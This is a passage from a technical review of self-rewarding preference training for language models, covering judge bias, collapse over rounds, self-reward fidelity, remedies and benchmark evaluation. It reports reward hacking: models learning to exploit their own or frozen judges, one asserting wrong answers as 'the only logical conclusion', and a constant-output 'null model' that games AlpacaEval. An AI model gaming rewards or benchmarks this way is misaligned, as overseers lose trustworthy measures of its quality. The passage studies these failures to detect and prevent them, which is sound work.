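- the most probable answer never has a probability below $c$, for any prompt in any round
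- its log-probability always exceeds the runner-up's by at least $\gamma$
- the DPO parameter $\beta$ is at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$

The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of pairs per round halves it. The term $B_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, decays exponentially over the rounds. The paper presents this decay as the reason repeated self-rewarding can make up for a poor starting model.

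That explanation is weaker than it sounds. The minimum probability $c$ also covers the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. $B_T$ therefore never exceeds $A$, even after one round, and all further rounds together can at most halve the bound. $A$ can also be very large for long answers. If the most probable answer to some prompt has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 0.00003. With 10,000 pairs per round, $A/\sqrt{n}$ is then 1.9 before the division by $\gamma\delta$. Because a probability can't exceed 1, a bound of this size gives no information unless the margin is large.

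The larger limitation is that the reward measures the model's confidence in an answer, not the answer's quality. Both the main text and the appendix proof define the self-reward as the answer's log-probability, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. The theorem therefore shows only how confident the model becomes in its most likely answer. A model that replied "Use a stain remover" to every prompt with complete certainty would satisfy it.

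In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by contrast, the reward is a written grade. A guarantee for that method would have to show that the grades track quality on the model's own answers and still do so as training changes the judge, and the theorem shows neither. Huang and colleagues note that a written grade fits their general definition of sharpening, but they didn't test one, and their proofs that sharpening succeeds use log-probability as the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* also says that extending its guarantees to full transformers, the networks behind current language models, is still an open problem.

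Other theory starts from consistency. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proposes replacing a model with the nearest one whose answers are consistent with each other. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* addresses accuracy more directly. It proves that, within a particular family of methods, favouring coherent answers under a pretrained model gives the best worst-case lower bound on accuracy. Its experiments didn't compare those methods directly, and a worst-case bound doesn't determine typical performance.

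### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Self-training can also succeed on questions where the model's own judgement is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) studied majority-vote rewards like those in TTRL. Training adds up the changes from many prompts and applies them to one set of parameters. If 64 wrong labels each push the model one unit in unrelated directions, the total push is only about 8 units, the square root of 64, compared with 64 units if they all push in the same direction.

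For each sampled answer, the researchers recorded how training on it would change the model. They could then calculate from the same answers the update that any reward would produce, and compare the direction of the majority-vote update with that of an update based on the correct answers. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. After correcting for sampling noise, they found cosines between 0.997 and 1.013 for five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Values above 1 are due to estimation error.

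They also corrupted the correct labels of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers in two ways. In one version, they flipped labels at random. In the other, they flipped about the same share based on length, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

| Labels flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
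| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Randomly flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$, so flipping 30% of them cuts the update to 40% of its size without changing its direction. With the length rule, the same share of wrong labels turned the update slightly away from the correct direction.

This helps explain how training on a majority vote can improve a model even on a question where the vote is wrong. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the other questions influenced the model far more than the wrong label did. Of 66 difficult test problems with a wrong majority before training, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had apparently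 carried over something it learned on other problems. It gained no outside information about the answers but applied what it knew more widely.

Majority-vote training and training with the correct answers led to different results, even though their directions matched at each step. On MATH-500, the first raised the accuracy of a vote among the model's answers from 74.7% to 77.2%, and the second raised it to 84.5%. The errors also accumulated slightly faster over successive steps than unrelated errors would.

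The study's evidence is narrow. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, briefly and only on mathematics. Their comparison of directions also leaves out questions that the model got wrong every time, because the correct answers provide no training signal there. Voting can still train the model on these questions, which are probably where its firmest misconceptions lie. The researchers predict that majority-vote rewards will fail where the same misconception affects many prompts.

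### When the shared error is a value

A mistaken value or a biased standard can affect every prompt in the same way. A judge that scores confident answers higher will do so whether the question is about wine stains, medicines or tax, and each label will push the model towards sounding certain. Going from 10,000 prompts to 100,000 cuts the relative effect of random errors by a factor of about three but doesn't reduce this bias. Averaging several grades per answer doesn't help, since every grade is biased the same way.

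This is an inference from mathematics, and the size of the effect will vary. When Wilson and colleagues scored their mathematics answers with an ordinary reward model, its errors shared a direction, but the cosine was still 0.98. A bias does the most damage when it often outweighs quality, as the length rule did.

Human labels may not completely remove a bias that a model acquired in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and on Gemma and traces differences in the values they favour back to the pretrained models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both base models and controlled for the data. A second judge from another model family could therefore expose some biases, but not those that both families learned from similar text.

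A method may extract the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests label-free methods on data in which another feature is more salient to the model than truth. It cites earlier work in which such a method sorted statements by the more salient feature rather than by truth. The labels would look consistent, so a consistency check wouldn't reveal the mistake.

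### Does pretraining already contain human values?

The best argument against this pessimism is that a model may not need to learn new values. Pretraining text includes advice, reviews, complaints, apologies and arguments about right and wrong, so a model that predicts it well must have learned a lot about what people like. Self-training then only has to make the model act on that knowledge.

Several results support this view. Dromedary's base model already did well on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and Internal Coherence Maximization's labels for helpfulness worked about as well as ordinary human labels. The biases that reward models inherit from pretrained models also show that pretrained models contain values of some kind.

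The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports a 2025 proof that every model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, which can be calculated from its token probabilities. The proof assumes that the training text consists of nearly optimal demonstrations. Web text doesn't, since it includes bad advice, such as scrubbing wine stains with hot water. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) makes a similar argument for SFT, where the assumption is more reasonable because someone has selected the examples. However, the model's standard for judging answers then comes partly from those examples.

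Token probabilities may also give a poor reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that rewards calculated from them depend more on an answer's exact wording and generalise less well than those from a reward model with a separate scoring layer. If so, a model can contain knowledge of human preferences that this method fails to extract.

The argument from pretraining is strongest for preferences that many people share and often write about, such as wanting an answer that addresses the question. It is weaker where people disagree, because the pretraining text contains many standards and a prompt such as "choose the more helpful answer" doesn't specify which to use. It fails for preferences the model has no way to guess. Wen and colleagues tested a preference for poems about the sun, but their prompt told the model only to pick the better poem. A company's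 own rules on refunds or medical advice would pose the same problem unless the prompt included them.

The team with the 8-billion-parameter model can use its 200 labelled pairs to look for shared errors as well as to measure accuracy. Suppose the judge gets 40 pairs wrong and picks the longer answer in 32 of them. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if the mistakes were unrelated to length, so the team should correct the judge's preference for length before generating more data.

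## Running repeated rounds and noticing when they fail

A judge's bias can do only limited damage in one round of training. If the trained model then writes and judges the answers for the next round, the damage can grow. A typical round has six steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, leaving out a fixed set that training never uses.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the judge score or compare the answers.
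4. Build preference pairs from the scores and discard the unreliable ones.
5. Train the model on the pairs with DPO.
6. Compare the new model with the previous one on the prompts set aside in step 1, and keep the better one.

A loop can run without step 6, but then nobody can tell whether the later rounds are helping.

### How many answers to sample and which pairs to keep

Most teams sample four or five answers per prompt. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier evidence that five are enough for a significant gain.

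Sampling more answers can make results worse if the best answer is still paired with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* sampled 200 answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried pairs from seven points in the distribution of scores. Pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean score with one two standard deviations below it gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2.0, about three points more than the usual pairing. Pairing two answers from the upper end of the distribution gave only 34.63%.

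Their solution is to use the best of all the sampled answers as the chosen answer, but the worst of only five as the rejected one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 is 2.7 below. Extra samples then improve the chosen answer without making the rejected one extremely bad. But these scores came from a separate reward model. If a model scores its own answers and is a weaker judge, the top answer out of 200 is more likely to be one it has overrated.

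Developers also filter the pairs. LLM-jp-4's developers drop a pair if one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, and *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) requires a score difference of at least 2. Together, these rules would remove every pair that includes either of the best two of the four graded wine stain answers. The detailed answer scores 2.00 points higher than the hot-water answer but is 2.2 times as long. The short cold-water answer is similar in length to the hot-water one but scores only 1.34 points higher. A team should count the pairs left after filtering before it starts training.

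A large score difference doesn't guarantee a good label either. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) trained models that read both images and text, using frozen Gemini models as judges. In one set of pairs, 52% of the chosen answers were correct. Keeping only the pairs with the largest score differences lowered that to 47%. Keeping only those in which the judge was most confident about the chosen answer raised it to as much as 87%. Filtering by confidence requires a judge whose confidence varies, so it would do little with one that gives nearly every answer the top score.

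More elaborate ways of selecting preference pairs have shown little benefit so far. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared randomly chosen pairs with active selection, which tries to find the most informative ones. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs whose answers differed most in DPO's implied reward. It had no consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long per training cycle.

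Active selection did help one model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, some of its runs collapsed, so its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge. With active selection, the score barely fell. Oh and colleagues tested only one form of active selection, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so other forms may work better.

### Fresh or stored answers

Whether fresh or stored answers work better depends on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested every order of fresh and stored answers over two rounds, measuring length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The stored answers came from UltraFeedback, and PairRM labelled both kinds.

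| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B after SFT | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Stored | | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Fresh | | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Stored | Stored | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Stored | Fresh | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Fresh | Stored | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Fresh | Fresh | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama did best with fresh answers in both rounds. Zephyr did best with stored answers in the first round and fresh ones in the second. Phi-2 hardly improved with either.

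Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, then high-quality ones once it can write good answers. To test this separately from the question of who wrote the answers, they also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the stored answers. In the second round, after Zephyr had been trained on stored answers, the Llama-3 answers raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more stored answers.

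They also propose a test that needs no training. For each prompt, a preference model compares two fresh answers with two stored ones. If the fresh answers win more than half of the comparisons, the team should train on them. They won 62% for the original Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The paper's formula gives the stored answers' share, but its conclusions only make sense if the score is the fresh answers' share.) The test was wrong in one case, when Zephyr scored 58% after a round of training on fresh answers but stored answers still worked better.

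A team starting from a recent Instruct model should probably begin with newly generated answers, but one starting from a base model may first need stored answers from another source, which would reintroduce an outside input.

### Fixed or updated reference model

The reference model in the DPO loss isn't used for judging, so a team can update it and still freeze the judge. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes updating the reference during training, either by moving it slightly towards the policy at every step or by replacing it with the policy after a set number of steps.

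Whether the reference model is fixed or updated seems to matter little for language models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a fixed reference as stable but less adaptable, and mentions one study in which an updated reference did better. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), updating the reference gradually raised scores on mathematics and on open questions by 0.4 points each.

Frequent updates to the reference can be dangerous, though. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), an image model stopped producing plausible pictures when the researchers replaced the reference every 32 steps. They then added a penalty that kept the reference close to the original model. Without such a penalty, small changes add up. If each of three rounds raises the log-ratio of a stock phrase by 2, each round makes the phrase about 7.4 times as probable as it was under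 the latest reference, and after all three it is about 400 times as probable as it was under the original model. A team that updates the reference should therefore also track the distance from the original model.

### When to stop

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B's success rate on programming problems rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which reviews this kind of failure, the collapse happened with a reward that a program could check, and penalties on drifting from the earlier model did not prevent it. So a run can collapse even when the judge makes no mistakes. These experiments used reinforcement learning, not DPO, but they are a good reason to save checkpoints often and test them during a round as well as at the end.

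Stopping too early can also be a mistake. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that a single update from a weak starting model can fail with substantial probability, however well the team carries it out. But its reward is the model's confidence, so the result doesn't establish how many rounds to run with a written judge. The practical rule is to continue while outside scores on unseen prompts improve, and return to the best checkpoint when they fall.

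### Signs of failure

| Failure | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Change in length | Average and median answer length on the same prompts | A steady rise or fall from round to round |
| Shrinking diversity | Number of distinct three-word sequences, entropy | Both fall |
| Scores bunched at the top | Share of answers with the highest grade, share of ties | Both rise |
| Preference for the model's own style | Judge's and people's choices between the model's answers and another model's | The judge picks the model's answers more often than people do |
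| Self-reward rises while quality falls | Self-reward and outside scores on unseen prompts | The two move apart |

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the average length of Llama's answers rose from 1,924 to 2,473 characters over two rounds in which it generated fresh answers. The model's length-controlled win rate also rose, so longer answers are a reason to investigate but don't prove failure.

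Outputs can also become much too short. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write short Chinese essays. The judge preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the training pairs. After training on 240 pairs, the model wrote essays with a median length of 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300. Restricting the data to pairs whose essays differed by at most 30 characters did not solve the problem, because the conversational style that the judge preferred also tended to be brief.

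**Diversity.** *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that models trained on their own output use common words more and produce fewer distinct word sequences, sometimes after only a few rounds. Performance on rare subjects suffers early. A laundry assistant might still give good advice on wine stains but start to recommend the same cold-water rinse for rust stains. A test set of common questions would not reveal this decline.

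When grades bunch near the maximum, as they did in Meta-Rewarding, they leave mostly ties and noise to train on. Grades would also rise if the answers had improved, so someone has to check a sample of the top-scoring answers.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own writing higher. In self-training, one model usually writes all the answers, so a fixed bonus would cancel when the judge compares two of them. But if the bonus is larger for answers more typical of the model, training strengthens the model's habits and reduces diversity. When a team mixes in stored answers from elsewhere, the judge may also reject better answers just because they are unfamiliar. No experiment covered here measures how much this bias contributes to collapse.

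A model's self-generated reward can keep rising while the quality of its answers falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows this most clearly. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on school maths problems, with the reward set to the log-probability that the same model would answer "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the correct answers. When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to repeat its result and assert that it was "the only logical conclusion", and these wrong solutions received high rewards.

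The outside test has to use a different judge and different prompts. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with a weak judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Lin's models improved by an average of 3.52 points on the exam questions used for self-training but got 1.42 points worse on questions they had not seen.

### Self-reward fidelity

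Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measure how reliable a judge remains as the model changes. Self-reward fidelity is how often the model's judgement of its own current answers agrees with that of an oracle, the outside judge whose verdict counts as correct:

$$\mathrm{SRF} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\big]$$

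Here $o$ is the oracle's score and $r$ the model's own score, both between 0 and 1. With yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two agree. The answers have to come from the current model, because a judge that was accurate on earlier answers may be inaccurate on new ones.

In each of three rounds, the models wrote five answers per prompt, judged them and trained with DPO. The main task was safety, where the judge decided whether an answer was safe and the oracle's approval rate measured quality. The oracle was GPT-5, so the results show agreement with GPT-5 and not directly with people.

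Llama-3.1-8B started with a quality of 89.9% and a fidelity of 84.8%. Over three rounds, its quality rose to 92.2% and its fidelity to 91.1%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started with nearly the same quality, 88.6%, but a fidelity of only 71.8%. With the same procedure, its quality fell to 45.4%.

Two models differ in many ways, so Zhu and colleagues also varied the fidelity of a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, by reversing some of its correct labels in the first round. They left the later rounds alone. Each run then continued in two versions, with new answers judged either by the current model or by a frozen copy of the original model. The table shows changes in quality in percentage points. The first-round figures are the total change minus the later change.

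| Fidelity of the first labels | First round | Later rounds, co-trained judge | Total, co-trained judge | Later rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −6.1 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −13.3 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −78.3 | −6.0 |

The model improved to 76.3% after the first round. A team that tested it then would have seen a success and continued, but the score fell 7.2 points over the next two rounds. The bad labels did little direct harm to the answers, and most of the harm came later, after training on those labels had changed the judge.

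Zhu and colleagues explain this by noting that answering and judging share parameters. An update that improves one can also improve the other, which is why good runs get better at both. But if wrong labels lead to an update that harms judging, the next labels will be worse. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a single step but not for a whole sequence of rounds.

Because the researchers corrupted only the first round's labels, the frozen judge went back to its original fidelity of about 85%. The experiment therefore shows that freezing a fairly good judge stops an early mistake from spreading, but not that a judge with a fidelity of 72% is safe to use if frozen.

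There is also no single fidelity threshold that applies in every case. Llama-3.2-3B improved for a round or two when the researchers corrected enough labels to raise its initial fidelity above about 77%, whereas Llama-3.1-8B was already losing quality at 76.3%. Qwen3-4B improved on science questions with an initial fidelity of 78.5%. These results come from single runs, so the exact boundaries are uncertain.

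Fidelity is also a weak measure because a judge that approved every answer would have a fidelity equal to the answer quality. For the original Llama-3.1-8B, that would be 89.9%, higher than its real judge's 84.8%. After three rounds, Llama-3.2-3B had a quality of 45.4% and a fidelity of 44.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B's two figures were also only about a point apart. The figures would be this close if the judges had come to approve almost everything. An audit should also report how many of the bad answers the judge rejects.

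### What an audit costs

Fidelity requires outside labels, because only an outside judge can show that the model's own judgement is wrong. For a measured agreement rate $p$ and $n$ checked judgements, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% agreement, the margin of error is about ±5.5 points with 200 judgements and ±2.5 with 1,000. In the Llama-3.1-8B runs, the one that lost 13.3 points started with fidelity 8.5 points lower than the one that gained slightly. If 200 judgements gave a fidelity of 78%, the true figure could be from 72% to 84%, which covers that whole 8.5-point range. Detecting a change between two rounds is harder because both measurements contain error. With separate samples, the margin on the difference is ±7.8 points for 200 judgements per round and ±3.5 for 1,000.

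Three rounds require four checks, one before training and one after each round.

| Judgements per check | Total | Time at three minutes each | Cost at $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 40 hours | $800 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 200 hours | $4,000 |

This is far cheaper than labelling a pair for every prompt in every round, but it still uses outside labels as an audit. A stronger model could supply them for a few dollars, but the team would then be measuring agreement with that model.

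Zhu and colleagues found that 32 labels were enough to distinguish a healthy run from a failing one, with fidelity estimates of about 90% and 73%. The reported standard deviation for the healthy run was 3.0 points, but the formula for independent sampling gives about 5.0 and is safer for planning. Small samples also contain few bad answers. If 90% of 200 answers are good, only 20 can test whether the judge rejects bad ones, and a measured rejection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points. Adding prompts that tend to draw out bad answers would help, provided the team reports those results separately.

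### Remedies

When a run's reward rises while quality falls, the 2026 handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends starting by reading the 20 highest-scoring answers to find what they have in common, returning to the last checkpoint at which the outside win rate was improving, and raising $\beta$ two- or threefold. It also suggests subtracting 0.001 from the reward for every token beyond 500, so a 900-token answer would lose 0.4. These are rules of thumb, and a length penalty would have made Qian's problem worse.

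Freezing the judge is the simplest structural change, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. It prevented most of the later losses in Zhu and colleagues' controlled runs. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between using a frozen and a co-trained copy of Qwen3 as the judge. Accuracy eventually fell with two other frozen judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, apparently because the policy learned to exploit them.

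Using several judges did not solve that problem. Rentschler and Roberts averaged scores given by the model itself and by three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned to write in ways that most of the judges scored highly.

Giving the judge a few correct answers helped much more. Accuracy remained stable when the judge had the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, and declined only slightly when it had 1%. Nobody has shown that such a small share would work for open-ended advice, where there is no single correct answer.

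Qian repaired the collapse in length by adding an SFT term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{w}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

This rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer probable, and $w$ sets the strength. With $w$ at 0.1, the median length recovered to 156 characters by one of the paper's two measurements and 213 by the other, and the model still won 77% of comparisons with the original. At 0.3, the improvement in style disappeared. The comparison used only 24 pairs, so the win rate is uncertain.

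Filtering by the judge's confidence also reduced harm. When Lin kept only pairs whose chosen answer had a confidence of at least 0.9, the average change on unseen questions went from −1.42 to +0.98 points, and all six combinations of model and judge did better with the filter than without it. Even ordering pairs by the correct answers gained only 0.80 points, so the filter mainly prevented damage.

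Zhu and colleagues' own defence, Projection Decoupling Defense, limits how much training on answers can change the judge. Before the first round, they collect 16 questions with the model's own answers. At the start of each round, they calculate which changes to the parameters would most directly alter the model's verdicts on these answers. They then remove part of every training update that lies in those directions:

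$$\hat{g} = g - \alpha\, Q Q^{\top} g$$

Here $g$ is the update, the columns of $Q$ are the protected directions, and $\alpha$ is the share of the update along those directions to remove, normally 0.5. If an update moves the model 3 units in a protected direction and 4 units in an unprotected one, the defence reduces the 3 to 1.5 and leaves the 4 unchanged.

The defence needs no outside labels and added 2.4% to the training time. Llama-3.2-3B started at 88.6% quality and finished at 84.4% with the defence, compared with 45.4% without it and 56.4% with CREAM, which discounts unstable rankings. Not training this model this way would therefore have been better than any of the three. For the three models that were already improving, the defence lowered final quality by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Tampering with the training prompts alone can also make a run collapse. In tests of this, the defence raised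 final quality under ordinary self-rewarding by 2.9 to 34.5 points, though a frozen judge did better on one of the two models compared.

The defence removes changes that would improve the judge as well as changes that would harm it. In a healthy run on Llama-3.1-8B, 45% of what it removed would have improved the judge and 40% would have harmed it, with the rest unclear. It therefore suits runs that are likely to fail, and a team can identify those only by checking the judge against outside labels.

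The team with the 8-billion-parameter model would have to generate about 50,000 answers per round and keep a frozen copy of its starting model as the judge. It would also need at least 200 outside judgements before training and after every round, on prompts it never trains on. If quality falls, the team should return to the previous checkpoint.

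## Testing whether alignment improved

A model can pass every check during training and still become only wordier or more polite. Public tests measure only parts of alignment, and their scores can rise even when alignment hasn't improved. Before trusting a reported gain, a reader needs to know what the test covers, how the judge is related to the training data, and how much the score varies by chance.

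### What the usual tests measure

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into an online demo of Alpaca, an early open assistant. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer to each instruction with one from a fixed baseline, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The plain win rate is the average of these probabilities.

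The judge favours long answers. One fine-tuned Mistral model that Yin and colleagues used as a starting point for SAPO wrote answers averaging 8,193 characters. Its win rate was 21.94% before controlling for length and 5.47% after.

The correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(a + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + b\,\gamma_x\right)$$

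Here $a$ is the tested model's strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. Suppose $a$ is −0.5, $\phi$ is 1, the last term is zero and the answer is longer by $s$. The predicted probability of a win is $\sigma(-0.5 + 0.76)$, or 0.56. Without the length term it is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.38, so the model is favored only because its answer is longer.

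The correction removes most, but not all, of the effect of length. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its plain win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its corrected rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail still raised its corrected rate from 25.3% to 30.3%. A gain of under five points may therefore be no larger than one from adding a sentence to the prompt. The correction also doesn't adjust for other surface features, such as lists and tone.

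Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the corrected scores and Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. The correlation covers 38 models of very different quality, so it doesn't show that AlpacaEval can distinguish two versions of the same model.

MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each with a follow-up. If the standard deviation of scores across questions is 2 points, the average has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{80}$, or 0.22. SAPO's lead over training on paired data, 7.45 to 7.37, is well within that error. The lead came entirely from the opening questions, where SAPO scored 7.76 and paired data 7.58. On the follow-ups, SAPO scored 7.14 and paired data 7.16, although Yin and colleagues present the 7.45 as a sign of strong multi-turn conversation.

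IFEval tests whether a model follows 25 types of instruction, such as limits on length or a required format. A program checks the answers, so no judge's taste can affect the result. But an answer that gives bad advice still passes if it has the right number of words.

**Knowledge tests**, such as those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, mostly measure what a model knows and how well it reasons. They are useful for finding damage from training if the scores are read separately, because an average can hide a large loss. In Yin and colleagues' comparison with SAO, the Llama model trained on outside labels gained 12.2 points on TruthfulQA and lost 20.0 on school mathematics, but its average fell by only half a point.

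### High scores for a useless answer

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) showed that a "null model", which returns the same irrelevant text to every instruction, could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. The best verified real model on AlpacaEval at the time had a win rate of 57.5%.

This deliberate attack shows that a judge's score can lose all connection with quality, and that length control doesn't prevent this. Anyone who had read a few of the answers would have noticed the problem at once. The attack doesn't make every honestly obtained score meaningless.

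Later work has kept the three tests, and the 2025 SAO study reports all of them, but it has also tried to improve the judging, for example by using several judges. Yin and colleagues had three more models judge Gemma before and after SAO. Its length-controlled win rate rose with all four judges, by 18.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo in the main test, 10.6 with Qwen 2.5 72B, 6.1 with Llama 3.1 70B and 4.1 with Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training data, because the main experiment used 60,000 pairs and most of the additional ones used 10,000.

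Another fix is to test the judge before using it. Qian required a judge to assess at least 75% of a set of pairs with known answers correctly, and the chosen judge got all 16 right. Two separate copies then judged each new pair in opposite orders, and a disagreement counted as a tie. These steps screen out weak judges and reduce order effects, but they can't remove a bias that both copies share, such as the preference for short essays that Qian's judge still showed.

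### When the judge is related to the labeller

An LLM judge may favour a model because it learned from the judge's own preferences or writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this preference leakage and measured it as follows:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model, the "student", on each set of answers.
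3. The three original models judged the students against each other.

The leakage score compares the win rate each student gets from its own judge with the average of the win rates it gets from both judges. The score is the percentage by which the first exceeds the second, averaged over the two students. If each student gets a win rate of 60% from its own judge and 40% from the other, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

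With Mistral-7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the answers:

| Relation between writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

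The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (−0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen 2.5 14B). It was strongest in the smallest student models that Li and colleagues tested, and weaker on mathematics than on writing.

The DPO result, 5.2%, is the most relevant to preference training. Li and colleagues attribute the drop from 23.6% with SFT to the training method, but the source of the text also changed. The related model wrote the answers in the SFT runs but only chose between them in the DPO runs. A result of 5.2% corresponds to win rates of 52.6% from one judge and 47.4% from the other, a gap as large as many reported improvements.

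The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own student models' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased won't help detect bias. A small trained classifier identified which student wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, which shows that the answers carry traces of their source. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style reduced the leakage score between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

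Rewriting did not help in a second experiment, which used human-labelled pairs. The researchers measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured its relative than it wrongly favoured the other model. The gap was 17.8 points with no remedy, 18.7 with rewriting and 18.3 with a warning in the judge's instructions. Only adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set lowered the gap substantially, to 7.3.

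To test JPO, Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo both to label the training comparisons and to judge the trained model's answers. The rise in the win rate on summaries, from 43.8% after SFT to 72.9%, could therefore partly reflect GPT-3.5-Turbo's biases. These biases are less likely to explain JPO's 5.2-point lead over DPO, because the DPO model also trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels and the effect may largely cancel.

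Human annotators checked a sample of the labels but didn't judge the finished models. Most of the annotators were from the United States or Canada, so their checks provide little evidence about preferences elsewhere.

### How large a difference has to be

A win rate of 50% on 500 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/500}$, or 2.2 percentage points. For two models tested on separate sets of 500 prompts, the difference in win rate has a standard error of about 3.2 points. That difference must exceed about 6.2 points to fall outside the usual 95% margin.

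**Shared prompts.** Testing both models on the same prompts usually reduces the error, because an easy prompt helps both. Suppose model A beats the baseline on 280 of 500 prompts and model B on 250, a gap of 6 points. Treated as separate samples, they give a standard error of 3.2 points, so the gap is inconclusive. But suppose A won and B lost on 80 prompts, while B won and A lost on 50. Only these 130 prompts contribute to the difference, and its standard error is

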